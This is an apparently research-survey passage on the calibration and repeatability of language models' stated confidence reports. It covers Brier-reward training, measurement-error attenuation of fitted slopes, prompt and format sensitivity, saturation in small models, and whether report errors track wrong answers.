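Some recent training methods reward exactly the behavior that would make a report a best forecast. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model by reinforcement learning with the reward

Y − (X − Y)²

which adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination. If an answer has probability p of being right, and the model's reports on it have mean m and variance v, the expected penalty is

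p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

The model can't reduce the first term without changing its answer. The second term penalizes reports that are wrong on average, and the third penalizes random variation in the reports. Training that fully succeeded would therefore remove decoding noise along with miscalibration. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for its own Brier-type loss, under which the ideal model puts all its probability on the number closest to the chance of being right.

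The chance that an answer is right depends on what the model can work out. Damani and colleagues remark that a written answer is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computation may still be uncertain which. Under this training, the ideal confidence report is the best forecast the model can make, and its remaining error is Berkson error.

Training has come close to the ideal only for some datasets and models. On HotpotQA, the set of multi-step questions that supplied the training data, Damani and colleagues' model had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. On six other datasets, its error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46. When the researchers told the trained model not to reason about its uncertainty before reporting its confidence, its error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09. Li and colleagues reduced a Llama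 model's error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04, but a Qwen model given the same training remained at 0.42.

The gap has a theoretical explanation. A proper loss, such as the Brier score, is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss over a restricted class of predictors need not produce a calibrated one. It also proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower such a loss. The noisy reports in the running example are therefore miscalibrated, since pulling them toward the mean lowers the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.172. The relevant loss is the loss on the questions the model will face, because training can eliminate any useful remapping for familiar questions while leaving one available for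 unfamiliar ones.

The Berkson description therefore fits a calibration-trained model reasonably well on questions like those it trained on, and correcting the slope there would do harm. The random noise in such a model's stated confidence also seems small. When Damani and colleagues had their model reassess its confidence in the same answer several times, the reports mostly varied little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

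On unfamiliar questions, a calibration error of 0.21 could come as easily from uniform overconfidence, which leaves the slope intact, as from a flattened slope, so the error alone doesn't show whether the slope is flattened. Models that weren't trained to report their best forecast have less incentive to do so, and Kumaran's evidence that reported confidence tracks readiness to commit to an answer counts against assuming that they do so anyway. If part of that readiness is unrelated to correctness, it would flatten the slope much as noise does.

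### Carrying a fitted slope to another prompt

A forecaster can leave the slope alone only while the amount of noise stays the same. Suppose a developer fits the running example's line under one prompt, then rewords the confidence question, which halves the noise from 0.10 to 0.05. λ rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are now right 93% of the time, but the old line still forecasts 89%. If the developer instead fits the line under the less noisy prompt and then switches to the noisier one, the line forecasts 93% for answers that are right 89% of the time. Overestimating accuracy is the more dangerous mistake for a system that decides which answers to trust.

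The same thing happens without rewording if the developer fits the line to averages of four reports and then applies it to single reports, because averaging four independent errors also halves the noise.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated this problem for medical risk models in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 simulated patients and applied them to 2,000 others, whose predictor measurements could be more or less noisy. They computed the slope of the actual outcomes on the forecasts, both on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 means the forecasts are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

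| Noise when the model was used | Slope of outcomes on forecasts | AUROC at fitting | AUROC in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at fitting | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Higher | 0.38 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| Lower | 3.11 | 0.655 | 0.745 |

Changes in noise damaged calibration, but constant noise did not. In the last row, the forecasts were badly miscalibrated even though AUROC had improved and the Brier score had improved from 0.230 to 0.220. A developer who tracked only those two measures would have concluded that the forecasts had got better. The simulated changes were large, with noise differing by a factor of two or four. The halving in the running example gives a milder value of 1.30, and reversing it gives 0.77.

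It is less clear how much the noise in language models' reports changes between prompts, because most studies measure something slightly different. Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask about the same answers and found that the stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. These changes reversed 4% to 9% of decisions made with a cutoff of 0.8. If the movement came entirely from independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance under both prompts, the noise would have a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.07, somewhat less than in the running example. Part of the movement may instead be a constant shift, which leaves the slope unchanged.

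*Look It Up* (2025) compared two prompt wordings on 100 queries with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and interpreted correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the reports as a sign of a reasonably stable signal. This is more reassuring about the ranking of answers than about a fitted slope. If the errors are independent and classical, the correlation between two sets of reports is √(λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are their reliabilities. A correlation of 0.86 could therefore come from two prompts with reliabilities of 0.86 each, or from two with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.98.

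*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) provides the most direct counterevidence. It tested three paraphrased confidence prompts on eight models judging other models' answers. The ranking of recalibration methods hardly changed, and their effects differed between prompts by at most 0.03 in Brier score on average. But 0.03 is a loose bound here, because in the running example, using the slope from the wrong prompt raises the Brier score by only about 0.001 even though the forecast at 0.95 is off by four percentage points. The paraphrases also failed to produce a usable report at different rates, from 1.8% to 10.7%, so two prompts may not cover the same set of answers.

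Low sensitivity to wording doesn't guarantee a high λ, because small noise can still be a large share of the variance if stated confidence barely varies. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) used ten wordings of the instruction to answer. On two of their datasets, the stated confidence in equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of only about 0.01 to 0.02, but it also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did.

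Changing the prompt can also change the slope without changing the noise. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which asked models whether one variable directly causes another, found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered one model's calibration error on three datasets. The prompt brought the model's stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy but did not consistently raise AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Whether or not the noise changes, the remedy is to refit the line under the prompt the system will use.

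Both the prompt and the questions have to match. Boe and colleagues warn that even when two studies measure a variable the same way, a calibration equation carries over only if the true values have the same distribution in both. A line fitted to the mixed question set would therefore be far too steep for the benchmark of uniformly difficult questions, even if the noise were the same.

### Comparing models with unequal reliability

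Suppose two models both have a true slope of 1 and the same distribution of true values as in the running example, but model A's reports have a reliability of 0.9 and model B's have a reliability of 0.6.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Slope on the true value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope on the report | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.33 | 0.27 |
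| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy at a stated confidence of 0.95 | 93% | 87% |

A researcher who compares the fitted slopes will conclude that model A's self-assessment is much better. A significance test won't prevent this mistake, because with 1,000 questions per model the difference of 0.3 is nearly three times its standard error. Comparing fitted slopes can also hide a real difference. A model with a true slope of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.9 would have the same fitted slope as model B, so their self-assessment would look equally good.

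Model A is the better choice for a user who sees one report per answer, and correcting the slopes would hide that advantage. But the advantage comes from more reliable reporting, so repetition can remove it. The average of six independent reports from model B is as reliable as a single report from model A.

The same amount of noise lowers reliability more for a model that uses less of the scale. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a standard deviation of 5.2 points out of 100, compared with 7.0 for Claude Fable 5. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would imply a reliability of 0.67 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.82 for Claude Fable 5. The study concludes that DeepSeek's reports carry almost no information about individual answers. That is the right conclusion for a user, but the model may still have a latent signal that its reports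 fail to express.

The models' average confidence in that study also ranged from 62 to 88 points, so a router that uses confidence reports from several models needs a separate regression line for each. Unequal reliability cannot explain every difference between the models, because the correlation between confidence and correctness was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and classical noise cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

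## How repeatable are models' confidence reports?

The running example assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a figure chosen for convenience. Measuring the real noise requires at least two confidence reports on the same item. How well the reports agree depends heavily on what changes between them.

### Where the variation comes from

Random decoding is the source of variation closest to textbook measurement error. A chat model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a stated confidence of 0.9 once and 0.8 the next time. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

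Greedy decoding removes almost all the variation that comes from random sampling. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) still recommends repeating tests at temperature 0, because floating-point arithmetic can produce slightly different results and providers sometimes update a model without notice. It also recommends accounting for caching, since a stored response returned a second time would look like perfect agreement.

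Greedy decoding does not affect the other sources of variation. The model may respond differently if the researcher rewords the confidence question or replaces a percentage scale with verbal labels. The rest of the prompt matters too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates one part of it by presenting the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asking for a confidence rating.

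Finally, if the researcher repeats the whole exchange instead of only the confidence question, the model may give a different answer, for which a different confidence may be appropriate.

These sources affect λ differently. Suppose the noise of 0.10 in the running example has two independent parts: decoding noise of 0.06 and a deviation of 0.08 specific to each combination of item and wording. Because of this deviation, one prompt always makes the model rate a given answer slightly too high and another prompt slightly too low. (The variances add: 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.10².) The correlation between two reports on the same item is then as follows.

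| What the researcher repeats | Random decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| A reworded prompt | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The wording deviation recurs each time the same prompt is repeated, so it counts as part of the signal. The resulting reliability of 0.89 is right for the true score under that prompt, but too high for estimating the slope on whatever the two prompts have in common. Dividing the fitted slope of 0.69 by 0.89 raises it only to 0.78, while dividing by 0.69 gives the slope of 1.

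A large average change between two wordings doesn't imply a low λ if it is mostly a constant shift.

### Asking the same question again

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions in six rounds, with the questions in a new random order each time. In every round, the models answered afresh and stated their confidence. Both models are now old, but the test is large enough to estimate λ closely.

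The averages hardly moved. GPT-3.5's mean confidence was 0.94 in all six rounds, and GPT-4o's was always 0.93 or 0.94. Confidence on individual questions was less stable. For GPT-3.5, the difference between two rounds on the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.040, nearly as large as the 0.045 by which its reports varied across questions. The difference contains the errors of two reports, so half its variance belongs to each:

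λ ≈ 1 − ½ × 0.040² / 0.045² = 0.60

Sun and colleagues obtained almost the same number by regressing each round's confidence on the previous round's, controlling for whether the previous answer was correct and for question order. The coefficient was 0.60 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for GPT-4o.

The noise in GPT-3.5's confidence reports has a standard deviation of about 0.03, less than a third of that in the running example. Their reliability is still lower than the example's 0.69 because the reports varied so little from question to question.

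The GPT-4o results also depend on when the researchers collected them. They ran four of the six rounds in December 2024, one earlier and one in February 2025. The standard deviations imply that the December rounds correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.89, and rounds from different dates at 0.75 to 0.81. Answers changed between correct and incorrect on about 1% of questions between December rounds and on 4% to 6% between rounds from different dates. An unannounced update to the model would produce this pattern, but the study did not test for one.

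Some of the variation also arises because the model changes its answers. Between two rounds, about 5% to 7% of GPT-3.5's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The repeatability of its stated confidence in a fixed answer might therefore be higher than 0.60.

The best evidence on how consistently recent models answer the same prompt concerns survey answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models play a panel of 30 survey respondents, and repeated the panel 20 times with new random seeds. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variance that lies between respondents rather than between repetitions. The median was 0.87. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one Qwen model reached 0.93, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.56 and DeepSeek 3.2 scored 0.52.

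In these figures, decoding noise still differs greatly between current models. The figures don't apply directly to confidence, because the prompts described 30 different people, so the answers should differ from one prompt to the next. If a model states 95% confidence on nearly every question, its reports vary much less between questions, and the same amount of noise would make up a larger share of their variance.

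### Rewording the question about a fixed answer

Meyer and colleagues took 99 trivia answers from each of two models, kept them fixed, and had each model rate its own answers three times. The original question asked for the probability that the answer was true. A paraphrase asked for the probability of correctness on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reversed version asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect, which the researchers subtracted from 1. The table compares each new rating with the original.

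| Model | New question | Average change | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

DeepSeek Flash gave these ratings at temperature 0, so the changes in its ratings come almost entirely from the wording. The changes in Claude Sonnet 5's ratings come from both the wording and decoding noise, because the service did not accept a temperature setting.

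Most ratings changed little, but a few changed a lot. When the question was reversed, four of DeepSeek's 99 ratings changed by at least 0.2. Practically none would have if the changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average size, 0.043. Estimates of the noise that assume a normal distribution therefore tend to be too low. Occasional large changes matter more than the average change for a system that accepts answers above a confidence cutoff.

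The sample is too small to show that one rewording disturbs the ratings more than another. The percentages represent between four and nine answers. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 10% for four answers out of 99 and 5% to 16% for nine.

The effect on AUROC is even less certain. The paraphrase raised it from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek, while the two new questions lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 for Claude. Only eight of Claude's answers were wrong after the researchers corrected the grading, so moving one wrong answer's stated confidence above that of 40% of the right answers would lower its AUROC by 0.05.

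Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested more questions but smaller models, and always used greedy decoding. After each answer, they had the model state its confidence, using one prompt for a decimal between 0 and 1 and another for a percentage. They compared the models' average overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each.

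| Model | Decimal | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Four of the five models were about equally overconfident under both prompts. The drop for Llama is hard to interpret because its percentage figure comes from only one wording of the task, while its decimal figure comes from three. The researchers excluded a wording if the model gave a readable confidence for fewer than 80% of answers. The GPT-3.5 rounds also showed that individual reports can be unstable even when their average is stable.

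Correlations between repeated confidence reports leave out how often a model fails to give a readable number, which can also change with the prompt. On a sentiment-classification task, Mistral 7B gave a readable decimal for 0.2% of answers under one wording of the task and for at least 94% under three others. Under the first wording, asking for a percentage instead raised the rate to 32%. A repeatability study can use only the items for which both prompts produced a number, and those items may not be typical.

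### Changing the response format

Ghosh and colleagues made a larger change, comparing three response formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing under a penalty for errors. They tested each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of six sets. In a plan registered before the study, they required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats.

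The three formats correlated weakly at best, with correlations of 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and that decision. If the formats were measuring the same thing, at least two of them measured it very badly.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their main study, they asked models to solve a task and then rate their confidence and six other qualities, such as effort and ability, from 1 to 10. To check the ratings, they repeated some of the tasks with four models in two separate versions. In one, the model rated only its confidence, on the same scale. The other replaced the numbers with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely".

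| Model | Confidence alone or with six other ratings | Numbers or phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The figures are intraclass correlations that count even a constant shift between formats as disagreement. Agreement was this high even though the models solved the tasks again each time and may have changed some answers.

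Part of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are matched. The range of 0.90 to 0.96 comes from changing the context while keeping the same scale, so it doesn't measure the effect of response format. The closest match to Ghosh's 0.13 between numbers and labels is the comparison of numbers with phrases, which gave 0.78 to 0.95. The difference is still very large, and several things could explain it.

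Saturation can limit the agreement between formats. In Ghosh's study, 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical reports were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation for another format to match. If all the reports of 90 or more were tied, and the models passed on 27% of questions, a rough calculation puts the highest possible correlation between numbers and decisions at about 0.62, so the required 0.60 was almost out of reach. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided rank correlations because these become unreliable when many ratings are tied.

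Saturation can't account for everything, because the models also passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. At a 0.9 probability of being correct, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns nothing. Either the stated confidence was too high or the model did not follow the incentive, and the correlation can't distinguish the two. Asking the model to decide under a penalty is a more demanding change than giving it a new set of labels, because it tests whether the model acts on its confidence as well as how it reports it.

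Pooling is another possible cause. A correlation over many models and question sets mixes differences between questions with differences between models. If one model states high confidence but often passes on questions, and another states lower confidence but rarely passes, the pooled correlation can be negative even though each model is consistent. Pooling can also inflate a correlation. When Ghosh's group compared stated confidence with a signal from the models' internal activations, the pooled correlation rose from 0.09 for the raw values to 0.83 after they recalibrated each model on each question set. They attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. Bhattacharyya's group calculated agreement within each task and then averaged the results, which keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from affecting the average.

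**Model size** also fits the pattern. The largest model in Ghosh's study had 7 billion parameters, and the smallest in Bhattacharyya's check had 30 billion. The high correlations between two wordings in *Look It Up* also come from large models. Xia and colleagues found that stability improved mildly with size, though not for every method of measuring confidence. However, among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and how much the wording of a task changed accuracy. Larger models may be less saturated, in which case size and saturation would not be separate explanations.

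No study has tested both kinds of change on the same models, so we don't know how much each cause contributes. The safest reading is that capable models report consistent confidence across similar rating scales, and that small models often do not.

### Repeatable reports that carry little information

A model that states 95% confidence on every question gives the same report each time, but its reports can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its reliability, λ, is undefined because the formula divides by the variance of the reports, which is zero. High agreement between repeated reports is therefore a good sign only if the reports vary across questions.

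Xia and colleagues measured repeatability directly in 11 models. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared how much confidence differed between answers with the same meaning and between answers with different meanings. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence differed by only 0.03 more between different answers than between equivalent ones. On PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure entities, it differed by 0.07 more. For P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True", the corresponding differences were 0.18 and 0.25.

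P(True) was less repeatable than stated confidence. Its standard deviation across ten wordings of the instruction was 0.05 to 0.07, several times that of stated confidence. But it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.64 on SciQ and 0.80 against 0.66 on PopQA.

A confidence signal that doesn't depend on the answer can still be useful. Xia's group showed this with a simulation that gave each question a difficulty and set confidence to the chance of a right answer at that difficulty. This signal reached an AUROC of 0.83 because right answers are more common on easy questions. It can help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

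Small models' confidence reports are highly repeatable but carry little information, mainly because they saturate near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions, using greedy decoding and a simple request for confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95 or higher, ranging from 72% to 97% across models. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68.

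Cacioli then applied a validity screen modeled on ones clinicians use to detect unusable personality questionnaires. A model fails if more than 95% of its reports fall on the same side of 50, or if at least 95% of its wrong answers have a confidence of 50 or more. All seven models failed. When Cacioli split the questions randomly in half, both halves gave the same classification for every model and response format.

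The screen is strict because it ignores all differences between reports above 50. A model that gave 95 to every right answer and 60 to every wrong one would fail, even though its reports separated right from wrong answers perfectly. GPT-4o in Sun's study would almost certainly have failed, since its reports averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of less than 0.06. Yet those reports correlated with correctness at 0.27. The AUROC values are better evidence of how little information the seven small models' reports contained. Even so, those models' few lower reports were not random, since the models' average confidence on a question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with its difficulty.

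Changing the scale did not solve the problem. When Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal classes instead of a percentage, the accuracy of five models fell from 59–76% to below 5%. The prompt had disrupted the answers, so the two scales could no longer be compared fairly. The models also gave no readable report for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so the remaining reports were not a random sample.

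Models also have to round their confidence to fit the scale. If confidence is spread evenly within each step, the rounding error has a standard deviation equal to the step size divided by √12. That is 0.014 for reports to the nearest 0.05, 0.029 for a scale with ten steps, and 0.058 for five labels. These errors are small compared with the noise in the running example, but the error variance from a ten-step scale would be two fifths of the variance in GPT-3.5's reports.

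Repeating a question does not reveal rounding error, because the same confidence rounds to the same number each time. Rounding can even make reports look more repeatable. If a model's latent confidence varies between 0.93 and 0.97, rounding to the nearest 0.05 makes every report 0.95.

### What saturated reports leave out

A model whose confidence reports are saturated may still have information about its errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals from Google's small model Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. With greedy decoding, 97.7% of the model's confidence reports were at the ceiling, and their AUROC was 0.554.

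The model's internal activations were far more informative. Cacioli trained probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from the activations, at six combinations of layer and position. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 at the first layer to 0.837 at a middle layer. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities, which needs no training on graded answers, had an AUROC of 0.701.

This gap limits what attenuation can explain. The reports were almost free of decoding noise, so averaging more of them under the same prompt would have left the AUROC close to 0.554. The information had been lost before the model produced a number, so rescaling identical reports can't recover it.

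Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 other questions ten times, then retrained it to state a confidence that matched the share of right answers. The planned experiment failed, lowering AUROC to 0.509. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly every training example had a high confidence target. When Cacioli included the remaining questions in an unplanned follow-up, AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format alone.

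The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on the test questions, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The answers changed along with the reports, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to judge. The result comes from one model and one training run.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten sampled answers and concludes that the retrained reports kept about three quarters of the available information. This comparison is unfair because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A user without the key can only count how often the samples agree, and models often repeat the same mistake. When Meyer's group used agreement this way, AUROC stayed below 0.80, though they used other models and only three extra answers.

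The retrained model's reports were almost all either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers to which it gave 5% and 77% of those to which it gave 95%. Between the two groups, accuracy rose by 0.55 and stated confidence by 0.90, a slope of 0.61. As in the running example, the model was overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Decoding noise can't be the cause, because the model decoded greedily and would repeat the same reports if asked again.

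## Is the error in a report related to whether the answer is wrong?

Errors in stated confidence that persist when the question is repeated are most damaging if they are larger on wrong answers than on right ones. There are good reasons to expect this differential error in language models, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that stated confidence has a persistent component largely unrelated to correctness.

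### One source for the answer and the report

A language model produces its answer and its confidence report with the same weights, and usually in the same context, so the error in the report may be related to whether the answer is wrong. The invented model in the first example named Astana as the largest city in Kazakhstan, with a confidence of 0.9, when the largest is Almaty. An overly strong association between the country and its capital could cause both the wrong answer and the high confidence. The assumption that error is independent of the outcome suits instruments like a nurse's scale, whose error doesn't affect whether the patient later falls ill.

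Whether this misconception counts as measurement error depends on what the report is supposed to measure.

| True value | Its size for the Astana answer | Effect of the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Latent confidence | About 0.9 | No error in the report, but latent confidence predicts correctness less well, so β is smaller |
| Chance of a right answer over repeated attempts at this question | Near 0 | An error of about +0.9, on a question where the true value is very low |
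| Share of right answers to similar questions | Perhaps 0.7 | An error of +0.2, which is differential if right answers to those questions have smaller errors |

The misconception affects a different term in the general formula under each description (β, Cov(T, E) or Cov(E, U)), but the data and the fitted slope are the same, so we can't tell from a flat slope which description is right.

Some misconceptions are stable. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra answers repeated the original mistake for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors and four of DeepSeek Flash's nine. One of these errors was about the identity of a boxer and another was about the origin of the ambulance. If a model gave a particular wrong answer on half of its attempts, that answer would recur three times in a row only one time in eight. But a stable wrong answer does not by itself show high confidence,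 and stated confidence in this study was good at identifying errors.

### Errors that repeat and errors that follow correctness

An error can repeat without being related to correctness. Suppose a model always overstates its confidence on sports questions, which are no harder than other questions, and does so equally on right and wrong answers. This error flattens the slope just as random noise of the same size would, but averaging does not remove it. In the running example, where the true slope is 1, the different kinds of error have these effects:

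| Error | Slope with one report per answer | Slope with the average of many reports |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, SD 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Error with SD 0.10 that repeats and is unrelated to correctness | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random noise, plus reports 0.05 higher on wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Random noise, plus reports 0.15 higher on wrong answers | −0.06 | −0.09 |

In the last row, averaging makes the slope slightly more negative, because it removes the noise and leaves the misleading part.

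A researcher could detect differential error directly only by comparing right and wrong answers that have the same true value, but that value is hidden. Researchers have instead kept the question fixed and varied the answer, or used another signal, such as token probability, as a stand-in for the true value.

### Several answers to one question

Kim and Kang tested five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from four datasets. They filled in an answer where the model's own guess would have gone and had the model write only the probability. They compared the reference answer with a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

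The right answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a wrong answer to the same question. It received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0.55. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, which were borrowed from other questions and received 0.183 on average.

In the same study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for the models' own answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a plausible wrong answer was available only for questions that some model had got wrong. Still, much of the 0.70 probably comes from differences between questions. Kim and Kang cite *ADVICE* (2026), by Seo, Lim and Kim, for the finding that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer. Meyer and colleagues say *ADVICE* attributes overconfidence partly to this independence.

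A report that doesn't depend on the answer has a different problem from differential error. If it depends only on the question, it is the same for right and wrong answers to that question. Its slope could even be exactly 1, if the model estimated the difficulty of each question correctly.

The confidence reported in Kim and Kang's test depended somewhat on the answer, but partly for reasons unrelated to truth. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with several accepted spellings for each answer, the models reported 0.114 more confidence in the reference spelling than in the first alternative listed, although both were right. The reference spelling was also closer to how the models write, matching a model's own right answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative.

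Models showed a similar preference on questions they had got wrong. A model gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence as the reference answer. The prompt did not reveal who had written the answer, so Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with its own belief instead of recognizing its own writing.

The 0.044 is a difference in confidence between two wrong answers, not between a wrong answer and a right one, so it isn't the excess confidence on wrong answers in the formula. The finding is better evidence that models give higher ratings to text they would have produced themselves, whether or not it is right.

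Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose another mechanism, which they call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a topic, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in the claim. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They describe the effect as a multiplier:

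stated confidence = k × latent confidence

where k is larger for topics the model knows less about.

To test this, they used P(True) to have Qwen3-8B rate several alternative answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They then added up the ratings for each question, giving less weight to alternatives that overlapped or were compatible with the main answer. At most one of the competing answers can be right, so the total should not exceed 1.

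Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that both the mean and the median total were higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, as suggestibility predicts. If the model recognized its own ignorance, the total would be lower on the questions it got wrong, and if its mistakes were firm misconceptions, the total would be about the same. Many wrong answers received ratings near zero, but a long tail of questions had very high totals. Part of that tail may be ordinary noise, because a rating can't fall below zero. When most alternatives should be rated near zero, the errors in their ratings are mostly upward and add up.

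Suggestibility doesn't necessarily flatten the slope. Suppose k depends only on latent confidence, so that a latent 0.3 is reported as 0.6 while a latent 0.9 is still reported as 0.9. This compresses the reported scale and makes the slope steeper. The slope becomes flatter only if wrong answers are inflated more than right answers with the same latent confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, without matching them on latent confidence, so their result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

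### Confidence and the later decision to commit

Kumaran asked what else stated confidence predicts. The design follows experiments in which rodents choose between two responses and then decide whether to wait for a reward. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then, in a separate call, rates its confidence by choosing one of ten verbal classes. Neither prompt mentions a later decision.

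In the second stage, the model sees the question and its earlier answer again, but not its rating. It must either abstain or commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user. The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

Kumaran tested four models on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and on ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered without reasoning first. The comparison signal was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled using separate questions. The table gives each signal's AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right and whether the model later committed to it.

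| Benchmark | Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: commitment | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
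| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 235B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence was a weaker predictor of correctness than token probability was in every row, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 compared with 0.62 to 0.80. It also predicted commitment better than correctness in every row, by a median of 0.13, while the median difference for token probability was 0.02.

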